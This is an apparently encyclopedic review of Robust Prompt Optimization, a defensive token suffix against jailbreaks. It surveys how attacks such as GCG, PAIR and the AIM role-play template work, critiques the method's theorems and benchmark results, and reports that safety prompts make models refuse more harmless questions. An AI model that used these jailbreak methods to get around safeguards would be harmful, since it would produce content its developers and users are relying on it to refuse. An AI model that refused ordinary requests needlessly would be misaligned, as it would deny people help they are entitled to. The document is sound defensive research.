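# Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO): defending language models against jailbreaks with an optimized suffix

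## Jailbreaks and the first prompt-level defenses, 2023

Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) is a method for defending chat models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written or computed to make a safety-trained model answer a request it would normally refuse. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) proposed it in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*. Their algorithm searches for a short string of tokens, the words and word fragments in which a language model handles text. Whoever runs the model attaches this string to every user message, without changing the model itself. The string is meant to make a refusal the most likely reply to a harmful request, even a disguised one. RPO followed a year, 2023, in which new attacks and defenses appeared in quick succession, and it borrows from both.

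A language model learns from a huge amount of internet text, including material that developers don't want a public chatbot to repeat. Developers therefore train the model further. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge candidate answers, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the preferred answers more likely. When someone asks how to build a bomb, the preferred answer is a refusal. The knowledge may well remain in the model, which is why the right prompt can still bring it out.

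Users of a chatbot write only part of the text that the model receives. The operator, the company or developer running the service, puts a system prompt before the conversation with standing instructions, such as to be helpful and avoid harmful answers. Special markers separate these instructions from the user's message and show where the answer should begin. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who can write anything that fits within the model's maximum input length but cannot change the system prompt or the markers. An operator can therefore add text around a user's message that the user cannot delete. A prompt-level defense uses this ability to change or add to the text the model receives, without changing the model's weights.

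### Three families of attack

People wrote the oldest jailbreaks by hand and collected them on public websites. Many of the popular ones ask the model to play a character without scruples or to act as if it were in an unrestricted mode. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classes these as needing only black-box access, meaning the attacker can send prompts and see the answers but cannot look inside the model. An attacker with white-box access also has the model's weights and can compute with them.

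*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) replaced hand-written jailbreaks with an automated search that requires white-box access to a model. The attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens to the unchanged harmful request. The search looks for a string that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. At each step, the algorithm uses gradients, which indicate how small changes in the input would affect the model's output, to find promising replacements for single tokens, then tests a batch of them and keeps the best. The finished string usually looks like gibberish. Zou and colleagues also optimized one string against several requests and several open models together. It then worked on commercial models whose weights they had never seen,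 an effect called transfer, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude.

In October 2023, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which returned to readable prompts but had a language model write them instead of a person. The attacking model sends the target a disguised version of the harmful request, a judge scores the answer, and the attacking model uses the score to revise its prompt. The method needs only black-box access. Each jailbreak of Vicuna-13B, an open model trained on ChatGPT's outputs, took about 34 seconds and cost about three cents in computing, while GCG took nearly two hours on a data-center graphics processor. PAIR succeeded on 88% of harmful requests to Vicuna but only 4% of those to Llama-2, which had gone through much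 heavier safety training. GCG succeeded on 2% for Llama-2. A low attack success rate on a defended model can therefore be due more to the model itself than to the added defense.

### What a success rate measures

These percentages are attack success rates (ASR), the share of an attacker's harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The hard part is deciding which answers count as harmful. The simplest method, keyword matching, counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. Alternatively, a second language model can grade the answer according to written instructions. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data. The average success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% by the model judge. Presumably most of the replies contained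 neither an English refusal phrase nor any usable help.

Keyword matching also does poorly in less extreme cases. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a standard test built on 100 harmful behaviors, compared six judges with the majority vote of three human experts. The keyword judge agreed with the experts 56% of the time, while the two best model judges agreed with them about 90% of the time. Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak tested on two Claude models. Its success rate was 40% on the first and 24% on the second under a rule-based judge, but 36% and 64% when ChatGPT did the judging.

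Results also depend on what the attacker knows about the defense. In a static attack, the attacker prepares prompts without reference to the defense, typically by jailbreaking the undefended model and replaying the same prompts against the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimizes prompts against the defended model. The JailbreakBench paper notes that replayed prompts give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. An attack success rate of zero on a static test may therefore mean only that the defense stopped those particular prompts.

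In 2023, researchers disagreed about how demanding the test of a defense should be. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) thought robustness to a white-box attacker was too high a bar for most purposes, because someone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing and doesn't need a jailbreak. They preferred to study cases where key parts of the system stay secret and the attacker has limited computing power.

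### Filtering, rephrasing and voting

Jain and colleagues also tried out the obvious remedies for GCG. Since its strings look like gibberish, a filter can measure how improbable a prompt is under a language model, a quantity called perplexity, and reject whatever scores too high. A prompt *X* passes if

$$-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i}\log p(x_i \mid x_{0:i-1}) < T,$$

where each term is the log probability of one token given the tokens before it and *T* is a threshold. Jain and colleagues set *T* just high enough to let through every plainly worded harmful request in a standard set. The filter then caught practically all GCG prompts on five models. It also rejected about 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% in a stricter version that checks the text in windows of ten tokens, and they considered losses on this scale untenable for a filter used alone. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and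 Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) is more favorable, on the grounds that legitimate messages are rarely improbable. Much probably depends on what users send: *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics.

The filter misses attacks written in ordinary prose. In the PAIR paper's static test on Vicuna, it cut GCG's success rate from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. Against GCG, the filter held up better than experience with images would have suggested. When Jain and colleagues modified the search to also keep perplexity low, it could not achieve both goals well. Strings that passed the simple filter mostly failed the windowed one, and the attack became much less effective. Shorter strings did somewhat better. Jain and colleagues attributed the result to the weakness of the text optimizers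 then available and warned that this might change quickly.

Another defense is rephrasing, in which a second model restates the user's message before the target receives it. An odd string of tokens rarely survives the restatement. With ChatGPT doing the rephrasing, GCG's success on Vicuna-7B fell from 79% to 5%. On Alpaca, another open model, it fell only from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca answered 95% of the harmful requests even with no attack. Rephrasing removes the adversarial string but relies on the model to refuse the request that remains. An attack that depends on the meaning of the message, such as a role-play scenario, could well survive a faithful paraphrase, although Jain and colleagues tested only GCG. Rephrasing also requires an additional model call for each message, and it lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 10 to 15%. It is also vulnerable to white-box attackers. Using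 Llama-2 as the rephrasing model, Jain and colleagues found an input that made it reproduce an adversarial string exactly.

SmoothLLM, by Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, rests on the observation that GCG strings are brittle. Changing a tenth of the characters in a string is often enough to disable it. The defense makes several copies of the whole prompt, alters random characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then takes a vote on whether the answers are jailbroken and returns one that agrees with the majority. Suppose that each altered copy independently fails to jailbreak the model with probability α. With *N* copies, the defense succeeds with probability

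$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

For ten copies and α = 0.9, this probability is above 99.9%. If α is only 0.3, because the jailbreak still works after a few characters change, it drops to about 15%, which is worse than the 30% for a single altered copy. Measurements also show that SmoothLLM works better against brittle prompts than sturdy ones. On Vicuna, it reduced GCG's success rate to 5% in the PAIR paper's static test but left PAIR's at 39%, and on JailbreakBench a popular role-play template still succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 90% without a defense. Using ten copies also requires running the model ten times for every message, and the altered characters make ordinary answers slightly worse.

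### Defenses made of instructions

An operator can also defend a model with a self-reminder, which places instructions before and after the user's message asking the model not to produce harmful content. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, tested it on 1,000 combinations of jailbreak and harmful question. Across all attack types, the success rate against ChatGPT fell from 66.4% to 28.1%. The reminder worked much better against GCG-style strings (41.2% to 6.2%) than against prompts that assign the model several roles at once (87.1% to 65.7%). On Vicuna-13B, it did not change the success rate of the multiple-role prompts. Reminders can also make a model overcautious. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defenses, Llama-3.1-8B with a self-reminder refused 22% of harmless questions that sound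 alarming, compared with 8% undefended and 10% with SmoothLLM.

Models are trained to be both helpful and safe, and Zhang and colleagues attributed the weakness to reminders that stress safety without specifying which goal takes priority when the two conflict. Their defense, goal prioritization, states that safety comes first. It adds two worked examples, a harmless question with a helpful answer and a harmful question with a refusal, and has the model briefly analyze each request before replying. Attack success against ChatGPT fell to 3.6%. Weaker models followed the instruction less reliably. On Vicuna-7B, attacks still succeeded 35.0% of the time, and the model's win rate against an older model on one set of ordinary questions fell from 72.5% to 50%. The examples and analysis also lengthen every exchange.

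Goal prioritization did face a kind of adaptive test. Zhang and colleagues wrote four prompts to try to make the model abandon its new priority, and the attack success rate on ChatGPT rose to 7.8%. This is somewhat encouraging, but four prompts written by the defense's own designers test it far less than an automated search would.

A simpler related method, in-context defense, puts examples of refusals in the prompt in the hope that the model will continue the pattern. Such examples appear to help, since three times as many attacks on ChatGPT succeeded when Zhang and colleagues removed them from goal prioritization. But they work poorly when the harmful request looks nothing like the ones in the examples. *SelfDefend* (2024) reports that an indirect attack, which hints at the harmful request instead of stating it, succeeded at least 99% of the time against in-context defense on GPT-3.5, Llama-2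 and Mistral.

### Adversarial training and the gap it left

Image recognition had met a similar problem years earlier. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to a person, can make a classifier mislabel it. The most successful remedy in practice has been adversarial training: at each step of training, an attack looks for the altered picture on which the model does worst, and the model then learns from that picture. In symbols,

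$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{A}(x)}\;\ell(\theta(\tilde{x}),y),$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, *x* for the original picture, *y* for its correct label, 𝒜(*x*) for the set of alterations open to the attacker, and ℓ for the size of the model's error. The inner maximization plays the attacker and the outer minimization the defender. A model trained in this way may still fail against alterations outside 𝒜(*x*).

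Adversarial training seemed to require too much computation for language models in 2023. Strong adversarial training for images needs fewer than ten gradient steps to find each altered picture, whereas a single GCG string could take hours. Jain and colleagues tried a substitute that needed less computation, adding human-written harmful prompts paired with refusals to a model's training data. GCG still succeeded at least 95% of the time. When they also trained the model away from the harmful answers, it broke down and repeated the same token.

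Zhou and colleagues concluded from this that the idea should be applied to the prompt, where text can be optimized while the weights stay fixed. They judged that perplexity and similar heuristics did not carry over to attacks other than GCG, and that several of the other defenses needed extra runs of the model. They rated safety instructions in the system prompt more highly, because these added little computation and helped against both readable and computed attacks. But people had written those instructions by hand, and an attacker who ran a search such as GCG against the defended model could easily find a way around them. In their view, nobody had yet stated a formal objective for such a defense or optimized one against an attacker who adapts to it.

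## How RPO optimizes a defensive suffix

Zhou and colleagues begin by describing the attacker they want to stop, who can try any jailbreak and keep switching to others until one works. The attacker has the weights of some models and can only send prompts to others. Unlike the altered pictures used against image classifiers, the altered request need not look innocent or even resemble language. Image researchers use the term "multiattack robustness" for protection against an attacker who can freely choose among attacks. Zhou and colleagues consider it the right standard for language models because switching attacks is much easier with text than with images.

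The RPO paper also sets three criteria for a defense. The defense should help against many kinds of jailbreak, add little overhead without making the model less useful, and work in the worst case, including against attacks its designers have never seen.

### Two losses and one objective

A language model produces text token by token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

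$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{|y|}p(y_i\mid x,\,y_{1:i-1}),$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *y<sub>i</sub>* its *i*-th token and |*y*| its length.

Let *x̂* be a harmful request in plain words, 𝒜(*x̂*) the set of prompts into which an attacker can turn it, and *x̃* any one of those prompts. Zhou and colleagues write *y*\* for the worst answer to *x̃* and *y*′ for the best, as ranked by a reward function that represents human preferences. Nobody can observe this function directly, and a search needs an actual text to aim at. GCG aims at an opening that agrees to the request, and a defender can aim at a refusal. The adversarial loss and the safe loss are then

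$$\mathcal{L}^{adv}(\tilde{x})=-\log p(y^{*}\mid\tilde{x}),\qquad \mathcal{L}^{safe}(\tilde{x})=-\log p(y'\mid\tilde{x}).$$

Each loss is zero when its answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. The attacker looks for the prompt with the lowest adversarial loss. The defender looks for the suffix *s* that gives the lowest safe loss on that prompt:

$$\min_{s}\;\mathcal{L}^{safe}(\tilde{x}^{*}\Vert s),\qquad\text{where}\quad \tilde{x}^{*}=\underset{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{A}(\hat{x})}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\mathcal{L}^{adv}(\tilde{x}\Vert s).$$

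The symbol ∥ joins two pieces of text. The suffix *s* appears in both the attacker's problem and the defender's because the attacker is assumed to know the defense and adapt to it. Zhou and colleagues omit *s* from their own formula, but their algorithm uses it in both problems.

They modeled this objective on adversarial training, but gave each side its own loss instead of having one side minimize the loss that the other maximizes. *y*\* and *y*′ are only two of the many answers the model could give, so a prompt that makes it produce nonsense lowers the probability of both. A low safe loss rules out harm only when the refusal is nearly certain. If the refusal has a probability of 0.6, up to 0.4 remains for everything else, including harmful answers with a different wording.

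### The algorithm

RPO searches over individual tokens, as GCG does, but with a refusal as the target. Zhou and colleagues chose this method because they found limits to having a language model repeatedly rewrite a safety instruction. Such rewriting mostly rephrases the instruction, which can improve a prompt that already works but rarely produces a new design. The resulting prompts defended against only a few jailbreaks.

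No program can search all of 𝒜(*x̂*), which contains every prompt that fits into the model's input. The algorithm substitutes a short list of known attacks and repeats the following steps:

1. Append the current suffix to each harmful request in the training set.
2. At fixed intervals, run every attack on the list against the request with its suffix, and keep the resulting prompt with the lowest adversarial loss. This prompt replaces the plain request until the next selection.
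3. For each position in the suffix, use the gradient of the safe loss, summed over all requests, to list the *k* most promising replacement tokens.
4. Draw a batch of replacements at random from these lists, and run the model with each one to find its exact safe loss.
5. Keep the replacement with the lowest total loss.

The exact test in step 4 is necessary because the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of a change as large as swapping a token.

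Suppose, with invented numbers, that three attacks on a request give the harmful answer probabilities of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.05. With natural logarithms, the adversarial losses are 1.61, 0.80 and 3.00, so the algorithm keeps the prompt with the lowest loss, 0.80. If the model refuses this prompt with probability 0.30, and changing one token of the suffix raises that probability to 0.60, the safe loss falls from 1.20 to 0.51. The same change might lower the refusal probability on another request from 0.80 to 0.70, which raises the loss there from 0.22 to 0.36. The total over both requests still falls, from 1.43 to 0.87, and the algorithm would prefer this replacement to any with a higher total.

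The jailbreak prompt that the algorithm selects depends on which harmful text serves as the target. One popular hand-written jailbreak tells the model to play an amoral character called AIM and to begin each answer with that name. If the target is a standard opening such as "Sure, here is", this jailbreak could work well and still have a high adversarial loss, so the algorithm would select a less dangerous prompt instead.

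### Settings and cost

In the version presented at NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference, Zhou and colleagues optimized a 20-token suffix on the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The search ran for 500 steps, with 256 candidate tokens per position and a batch size of 64. If each candidate suffix changes a single token, as in GCG, the algorithm tests 64 of the 5,120 possible changes at each step. The training requests were 25 instructions drawn at random from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. The attacks were GCG, PAIR and hand-written jailbreaks from a public website. The optimization took a few hours on one A100, a data-center graphics processor. The operator places the finished suffix after the user's message, as part of the system prompt.

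The algorithm selected attacks every 50 steps, so the attacker had about ten chances to respond to the changing suffix. Each time, Zhou and colleagues generated new GCG and PAIR prompts with the current suffix in place, but the hand-written prompts did not change. Between selections, the algorithm improved the suffix against a fixed set of prompts.

The attacker in this loop was probably much weaker than the one in the threat model. Ten rounds with 25 instructions require 250 new GCG strings. At the speed measured in the PAIR paper, nearly two hours per string, full runs would have taken about 500 hours. Zhou and colleagues describe running several iterations of such attacks at this stage, which is consistent with the whole optimization taking a few hours. Limiting the list to three kinds of attack is a further simplification, since success against any one attack only gives an upper limit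 on a defense's strength, as *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) points out.

### Why a suffix might strengthen refusals

Zhou and colleagues think the suffix strengthens the model's existing tendency to refuse rather than adding a new one. This would explain why a suffix optimized on one model can help another. If safety training has taught both models to refuse harmful requests, tokens that make refusal more likely in one may do the same in the other, and the type of jailbreak may matter little.

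Their evidence is indirect. In tests with hand-written jailbreaks, the suffix had less effect on Vicuna, which had little safety training. They saw no unnecessary refusals of ordinary requests, even though they had optimized the suffix only on harmful ones. They also found that optimizing a defensive suffix took about an eighth as much computation as optimizing a GCG string, which they attribute to the model's existing inclination to refuse. But GCG used a batch size of 512 and RPO used 64, both for 500 steps, so the difference may simply follow from these settings, unless the smaller batch was enough because refusals are easy to elicit.

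*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence for safety instructions written by people. It examined the internal states of eight open chat models using pairs of harmful and harmless questions that shared a verb, such as how to capture a person and how to capture precious moments on a family trip. Even without a safety prompt, the two kinds of question produced clearly different internal states. Adding a safety prompt moved both groups in a direction associated with more refusals, without separating them noticeably further. With Llama-2's official safety prompt, Vicuna's rate of complying with harmful questions fell from 21% to 5%, while its refusals of harmless ones rose from 1% to 8%. Llama-2 already refused all the harmful questions without the prompt, and adding it raised the model's refusals of harmless ones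 from 4% to 21%.

Long, Wang and colleagues (*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, 2025) found much the same in LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes both images and text. Safety reminders made the model more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless queries, an effect they call a safety shift. Rewriting the query instead tended to widen the gap in refusals between the two kinds of query.

These results make it plausible that added text can amplify an existing tendency to refuse. They also suggest that such text may make a model refuse harmless questions, which RPO's objective does not account for because the safe loss does not reward answering them. (*Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo et al., 2024) proposes a similar method, Prompt Adversarial Tuning, that includes harmless prompts in the optimization.) But neither group of researchers behind these results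 tested RPO, and a computed string of tokens may affect a model differently from readable instructions.

### What the theorems guarantee

Zhou and colleagues also give four theoretical results about how well a suffix should work on new requests and against new attackers. Let *R*(*y* | *x̃*) be a score between 0 and 1 for the desired answer *y*, such as the probability of a refusal. Let τ be the attacker used in training and ζ the attacker the model later faces, with 𝒜<sub>τ</sub> and 𝒜<sub>ζ</sub> the prompts available to each. For a single request, they define the benefit of RPO, which they call Diff, as

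$$\max_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{A}(\hat{x})}\;\min_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{A}_{\tau}(\hat{x})}R(y\mid\tilde{x})\;-\;\min_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{A}_{\zeta}(\hat{x})}R(y\mid\tilde{x}).$$

The expression before the minus sign is apparently meant to be the defended model's score, and the one after it the undefended model's. But the formula contains no suffix. The maximum and the minimum before the minus sign both range over *x̃*, so the maximum has no effect. Taken literally, the benefit against the training attacker is always zero. Presumably the maximum should range over suffixes:

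$$\max_{s}\;\min_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{A}_{\tau}(\hat{x})}R(y\mid\tilde{x}\Vert s)\;-\;\min_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{A}_{\zeta}(\hat{x})}R(y\mid\tilde{x}).$$

With this correction, Proposition 3.1, which covers the easiest case, holds. The best suffix cannot make the defense worse than having no suffix on the training requests and against the training attacker, because the defender could always leave the suffix empty. However, the algorithm may not find the best suffix.

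Lemma 3.2 extends the result to new requests of the same kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average benefit on new requests is no lower than the average on the *n* training requests minus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 25 requests and 95% confidence, this slack is about 0.24, so an average benefit of 0.50 in training would guarantee only 0.26 on new requests. Even 0.26 is too high, because the formula applies to a suffix chosen before seeing the sample, whereas RPO fits the suffix to those 25 requests.

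The standard correction allows for every suffix that the search could have chosen. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, give the corresponding bound for prompts. For a single prompt of *L* tokens from a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens, the slack becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{L\log|V|+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With a 20-token suffix and Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000, the slack is about 2.05. The guarantee is therefore uninformative, because the benefit cannot exceed 1. Bringing the slack back down to 0.24 would take roughly 1,750 training requests.

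Tighter bounds are available for prompts to which a language model assigns high probability, but they help little with a meaningless string of tokens. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) compares prompts for detecting hate speech. A long prompt optimized only for accuracy had an error rate of 8.7% on the training examples and 14.1% on new ones, and the guaranteed upper limit on its error was above 100%. When the search also rewarded likely wording, it selected "Is this hate speech?", which had an error rate of 11.2% on new examples and a guaranteed limit of 46.8%. Akinwande and colleagues note that optimized prompts often do nearly as well on new data as on the data used to choose them, but without a useful bound, only tests can establish whether RPO's suffix works on new requests.

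The results for an unknown attacker have a more serious problem, because the corrected formula never measures the defended model under the new attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the training attacker reduces the refusal probability to 0.30 without the suffix and 0.80 with it, so the benefit is 0.50. A stronger attacker then reduces the undefended model's refusal probability to 0.10. The formula now gives a benefit of 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, but the 0.80 still comes from the training attacker's prompts. Even if the suffix were useless against the new attacker, leaving the refusal probability at 0.10, the formula would still give 0.70.

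Theorem 3.4 combines new requests with a new attacker. If *p*<sub>ζ,τ</sub> is the probability that the new attacker is stronger than the training attacker on a given request, the theorem puts the benefit at no less than

$$\text{training benefit}-\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}+n\,p_{\zeta,\tau}.$$

The *p*<sub>ζ,τ</sub> term has a plus sign, so the guaranteed benefit rises as the new attacker gets stronger, even though Zhou and colleagues interpret a high *p*<sub>ζ,τ</sub> as a warning that the defense may degrade. With 25 requests and a probability of 0.5, the term alone is 12.5, but the benefit can be at most 1. The factor *n* looks like an averaging mistake, but removing it would not change the sign.

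Proposition 3.3, which covers a new attacker on the training requests, has the same plus sign and also fails when the new attacker is weaker. If this attacker reduces the undefended model's refusal probability only to 0.50, the benefit is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, but the proposition requires at least 0.50. The error is in the last step of the proof, which replaces a difference that can be negative with a nonnegative count.

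Zhou and colleagues use the proposition to conclude that a suffix optimized against a strong attacker will also work against a weaker one. A simpler argument supports this when the strong attacker could have used every prompt available to the weaker one, because the weaker attacker's worst prompt is then no worse than the strong attacker's. This guarantee does not cover prompts that the strong attacker could not have used.

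## What the authors measured in 2024

Zhou and colleagues published two main sets of results, one in a February 2024 preprint and one in the NeurIPS version later that year. They changed the models, attacks and tests between the two, so most numbers in one version have no direct counterpart in the other.

### The February 2024 preprint

For the preprint, the authors optimized a suffix on Starling-7B, an open chat model, against four jailbreaks: GCG, two role-play prompts, and a prompt that dictates a gleeful opening for the reply and forbids words such as "cannot" and "unfortunately". They then tested the suffix against 20 jailbreaks not used in the optimization. The average success rate on Starling fell from 84% to 8.66%.

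Starling had a lot of room for improvement. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark with 400 harmful text behaviors and its own judge, reports that Starling complied with 57% of the requests without any jailbreak, compared with 20% for Vicuna-13B. Starling had learned rather few refusals, so the preprint's result is somewhat hard to reconcile with the idea that a suffix only strengthens refusals the model has already learned. Perhaps optimizing the suffix on the model it will protect matters as much as that model's safety training.

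On Llama-2-7B, which has extensive safety training, RPO's advantage over other defenses was less clear. A suffix optimized on Llama-2 lowered GCG's success from 84% to 0%, but so did the perplexity filter and goal prioritization. The prompt with forbidden words succeeded 50% of the time without a defense, 38% with goal prioritization and 22% with RPO, which fell to 10% when the suffix was doubled to 40 tokens. The suffix optimized on Llama-2 protected it no better than the one optimized on Starling. Zhou and colleagues suspected that Llama-2 already resisted some of the training jailbreaks, which would leave the search less to improve.

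The preprint's abstract also reports that a defense cut the success rate of GUARD on GPT-4 from 92% to 6%. GUARD is an attack in which language models play roles to write readable jailbreaks, and Zhou and Wang, two of RPO's three authors, also worked on it. RPO alone lowered the rate only to 20%, and reaching 6% also required worked examples in the prompt. Adding the examples cut GPT-4's score to 81.84 on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to ordinary instructions with reference answers. The suffix alone lowered scores by about one to five points on the four models tested, with the smallest loss on GPT-4 (95.28 to 94.29) and the largest on Llama-2-7B (71.12 to 66.21).

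### Known attacks on JailbreakBench

In the NeurIPS version, the main test on JailbreakBench used the same three attacks that were used to optimize the suffix: GCG, PAIR and the hand-written AIM role-play template. The table gives some of the attack success rates, in percent. "Few-shot" means that the prompt included examples of refusals.

| Defense | PAIR, GPT-4 | PAIR, Vicuna | PAIR, Llama-2-7B | GCG, Vicuna | AIM, Vicuna |
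|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 82 | 4 | 58 | 79 |
| SmoothLLM | 25 | 47 | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| Perplexity filter | 43 | 81 | 4 | 1 | 79 |
| Rephrasing | 35 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| Few-shot | 10 | 27 | 6 | 1 | 41 |
| RPO | 6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

RPO had the lowest attack success rate against PAIR on both Vicuna and GPT-4. The GPT-4 result is remarkable because the suffix was computed on Llama-2, and nobody outside OpenAI could compute gradients on GPT-4. But ready-made few-shot examples of refusals did nearly as well on GPT-4, where PAIR succeeded 10% of the time with the examples and 6% with RPO. Zhou and colleagues give no error bars, citing the cost of evaluating language models. With only 100 behaviors, a measured rate of 6% could easily reflect a true rate anywhere from 2% to 13%, so these results don't settle which defense is better on GPT-4. RPO's advantage over the examples is more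 convincing on Qwen, another open chat model, where PAIR succeeded 16% of the time with the examples and 4% with RPO.

Zhou and colleagues emphasize that Llama-2 with RPO was the first fully robust model on JailbreakBench, but Llama-2 already resisted most of these attacks. Without any defense, PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests, GCG on 2% and the AIM template on none, so the suffix had only six jailbreaks to stop out of 300 attempts. The perplexity filter and rephrasing also reduced GCG's success rate on this model to zero.

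Attack success rates on undefended models depend heavily on the test. GCG succeeded against Llama-2-7B 84% of the time in the preprint, 2% on JailbreakBench and 31.9% on HarmBench. Chao and colleagues, who built JailbreakBench, attributed its low GCG rates mainly to harder behaviors and a more conservative judge, Llama Guard, which is a model trained to recognize unsafe conversations. In their comparison of judges, Llama Guard missed 47% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless answers. They accepted the misses to keep false alarms rare. A few attacks may therefore have succeeded even where this judge recorded a rate of 0%.

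RPO did worst against the AIM template on Vicuna, where the success rate only fell from 79% to 70%. Rephrasing lowered it to 15%. AIM was one of the three attacks used in the optimization, so the weak result can't be explained by an unfamiliar jailbreak. Besides Vicuna's light safety training, a likely reason is that the search ran on Llama-2, which refused every AIM prompt even without RPO. A search on that model would provide little information about how to stop AIM on a model that is vulnerable to it.

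The figures for the closed models also have a problem. The rates without a defense, with SmoothLLM and with the perplexity filter are identical to those Chao and colleagues published in the first version of JailbreakBench, so Zhou and colleagues probably took them from there. But the closed models were changing in the meantime. Chao and colleagues note that GCG's success on the GPT models dropped to about 5% after they released the prompts, probably because of safety patches. RPO's apparent reduction of GCG on GPT-3.5 from 34% to 0% may therefore be due more to these patches than to the suffix. Patches are a less plausible explanation for the PAIR result on GPT-4, since the rephrased prompts still succeeded 35% of the time.

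### New attacks on HarmBench

HarmBench is a harder test of transfer. Zhou and colleagues kept the suffix from Llama-2 and ran six attacks, four of which they had not used in the optimization:

- AutoDAN starts from hand-written jailbreaks and evolves them with a genetic algorithm.
- TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, has a language model refine prompts much as PAIR does, but along several branches.
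- The few-shot attack puts examples in the prompt to elicit harmful answers.
- PAP, or Persuasive Adversarial Prompt, rewrites the request with techniques of persuasion.

The next table shows attack success rates in percent without and with RPO. The fourth column averages the four attacks that were not used to optimize the suffix.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Four new attacks | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
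| Vicuna-13B | 65.6 → 17.7 | 50.3 → 32.5 | 43.0 → 31.9 | 48.0 → 29.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 31.9 → 6.7 | 9.4 → 5.0 | 4.2 → 2.0 | 9.7 → 3.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.6 → 9.3 | 36.3 → 29.4 | 21.1 → 18.0 | 27.2 → 18.5 |
| GPT-4 | 22.3 → 9.0 | 33.8 → 31.2 | 14.8 → 13.5 | 19.2 → 15.7 |

No attack success rate rose, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that RPO is universally effective against harmful queries. But GCG accounts for most of the average improvement on every model except Vicuna. On GPT-4, the success rate of the four new attacks together fell by little more than one percentage point. The suffix clearly disrupts computed strings, as the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM also do well, but the evidence that it stops readable jailbreaks on a strong model is much weaker.

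The two benchmarks' results for PAIR on GPT-4 are especially hard to reconcile. RPO lowered the attack's success rate from 50% to 6% on JailbreakBench, but only from 33.8% to 31.2% on HarmBench. The HarmBench difference is about ten requests out of 400, which could be chance. The other models show the same pattern in a milder form. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 16% on JailbreakBench and from 50.3% to 32.5% on HarmBench.

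Zhou and colleagues point to HarmBench's wider range of behaviors to explain the gap. The benchmark includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text and "contextual" requests that come with background text, and the 25 training instructions covered neither. In the benchmark's own runs, contextual behaviors were considerably easier to elicit than standard ones. But new kinds of request can't explain the whole gap, because half of the 400 behaviors are standard and much like those on JailbreakBench. *HarmBench* reports that PAIR succeeded on 39% of the standard behaviors on a version of GPT-4 with almost the same undefended rate (33.0%). If the suffix had protected against the standard behaviors as well as it did on JailbreakBench and had done nothing for the others, the overall rate would still have fallen to about 16%.

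Errors by the judges don't explain the difference either. If Llama Guard missed half of the successful attacks on the defended model, the true attack success rate on JailbreakBench would be around 12%, still far below 31%.

A better explanation for the difference between the two benchmarks may be how the attack prompts were prepared. The main JailbreakBench test replayed fixed prompts, and almost any addition might break some of them. On HarmBench, PAIR normally works on each target model directly. If it did so with the suffix in place, it could look for prompts that worked despite the suffix. Zhou and colleagues call their HarmBench figures transfer rates, so it is unclear whether PAIR was run this way. The version of GPT-4 may also have differed, and a suffix that works on one version may not work on another. Until someone separates these causes, the HarmBench figures seem the safer guide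 to what an operator could expect, because they cover four times as many behaviors and more attacks.

### Attackers who know about the defense

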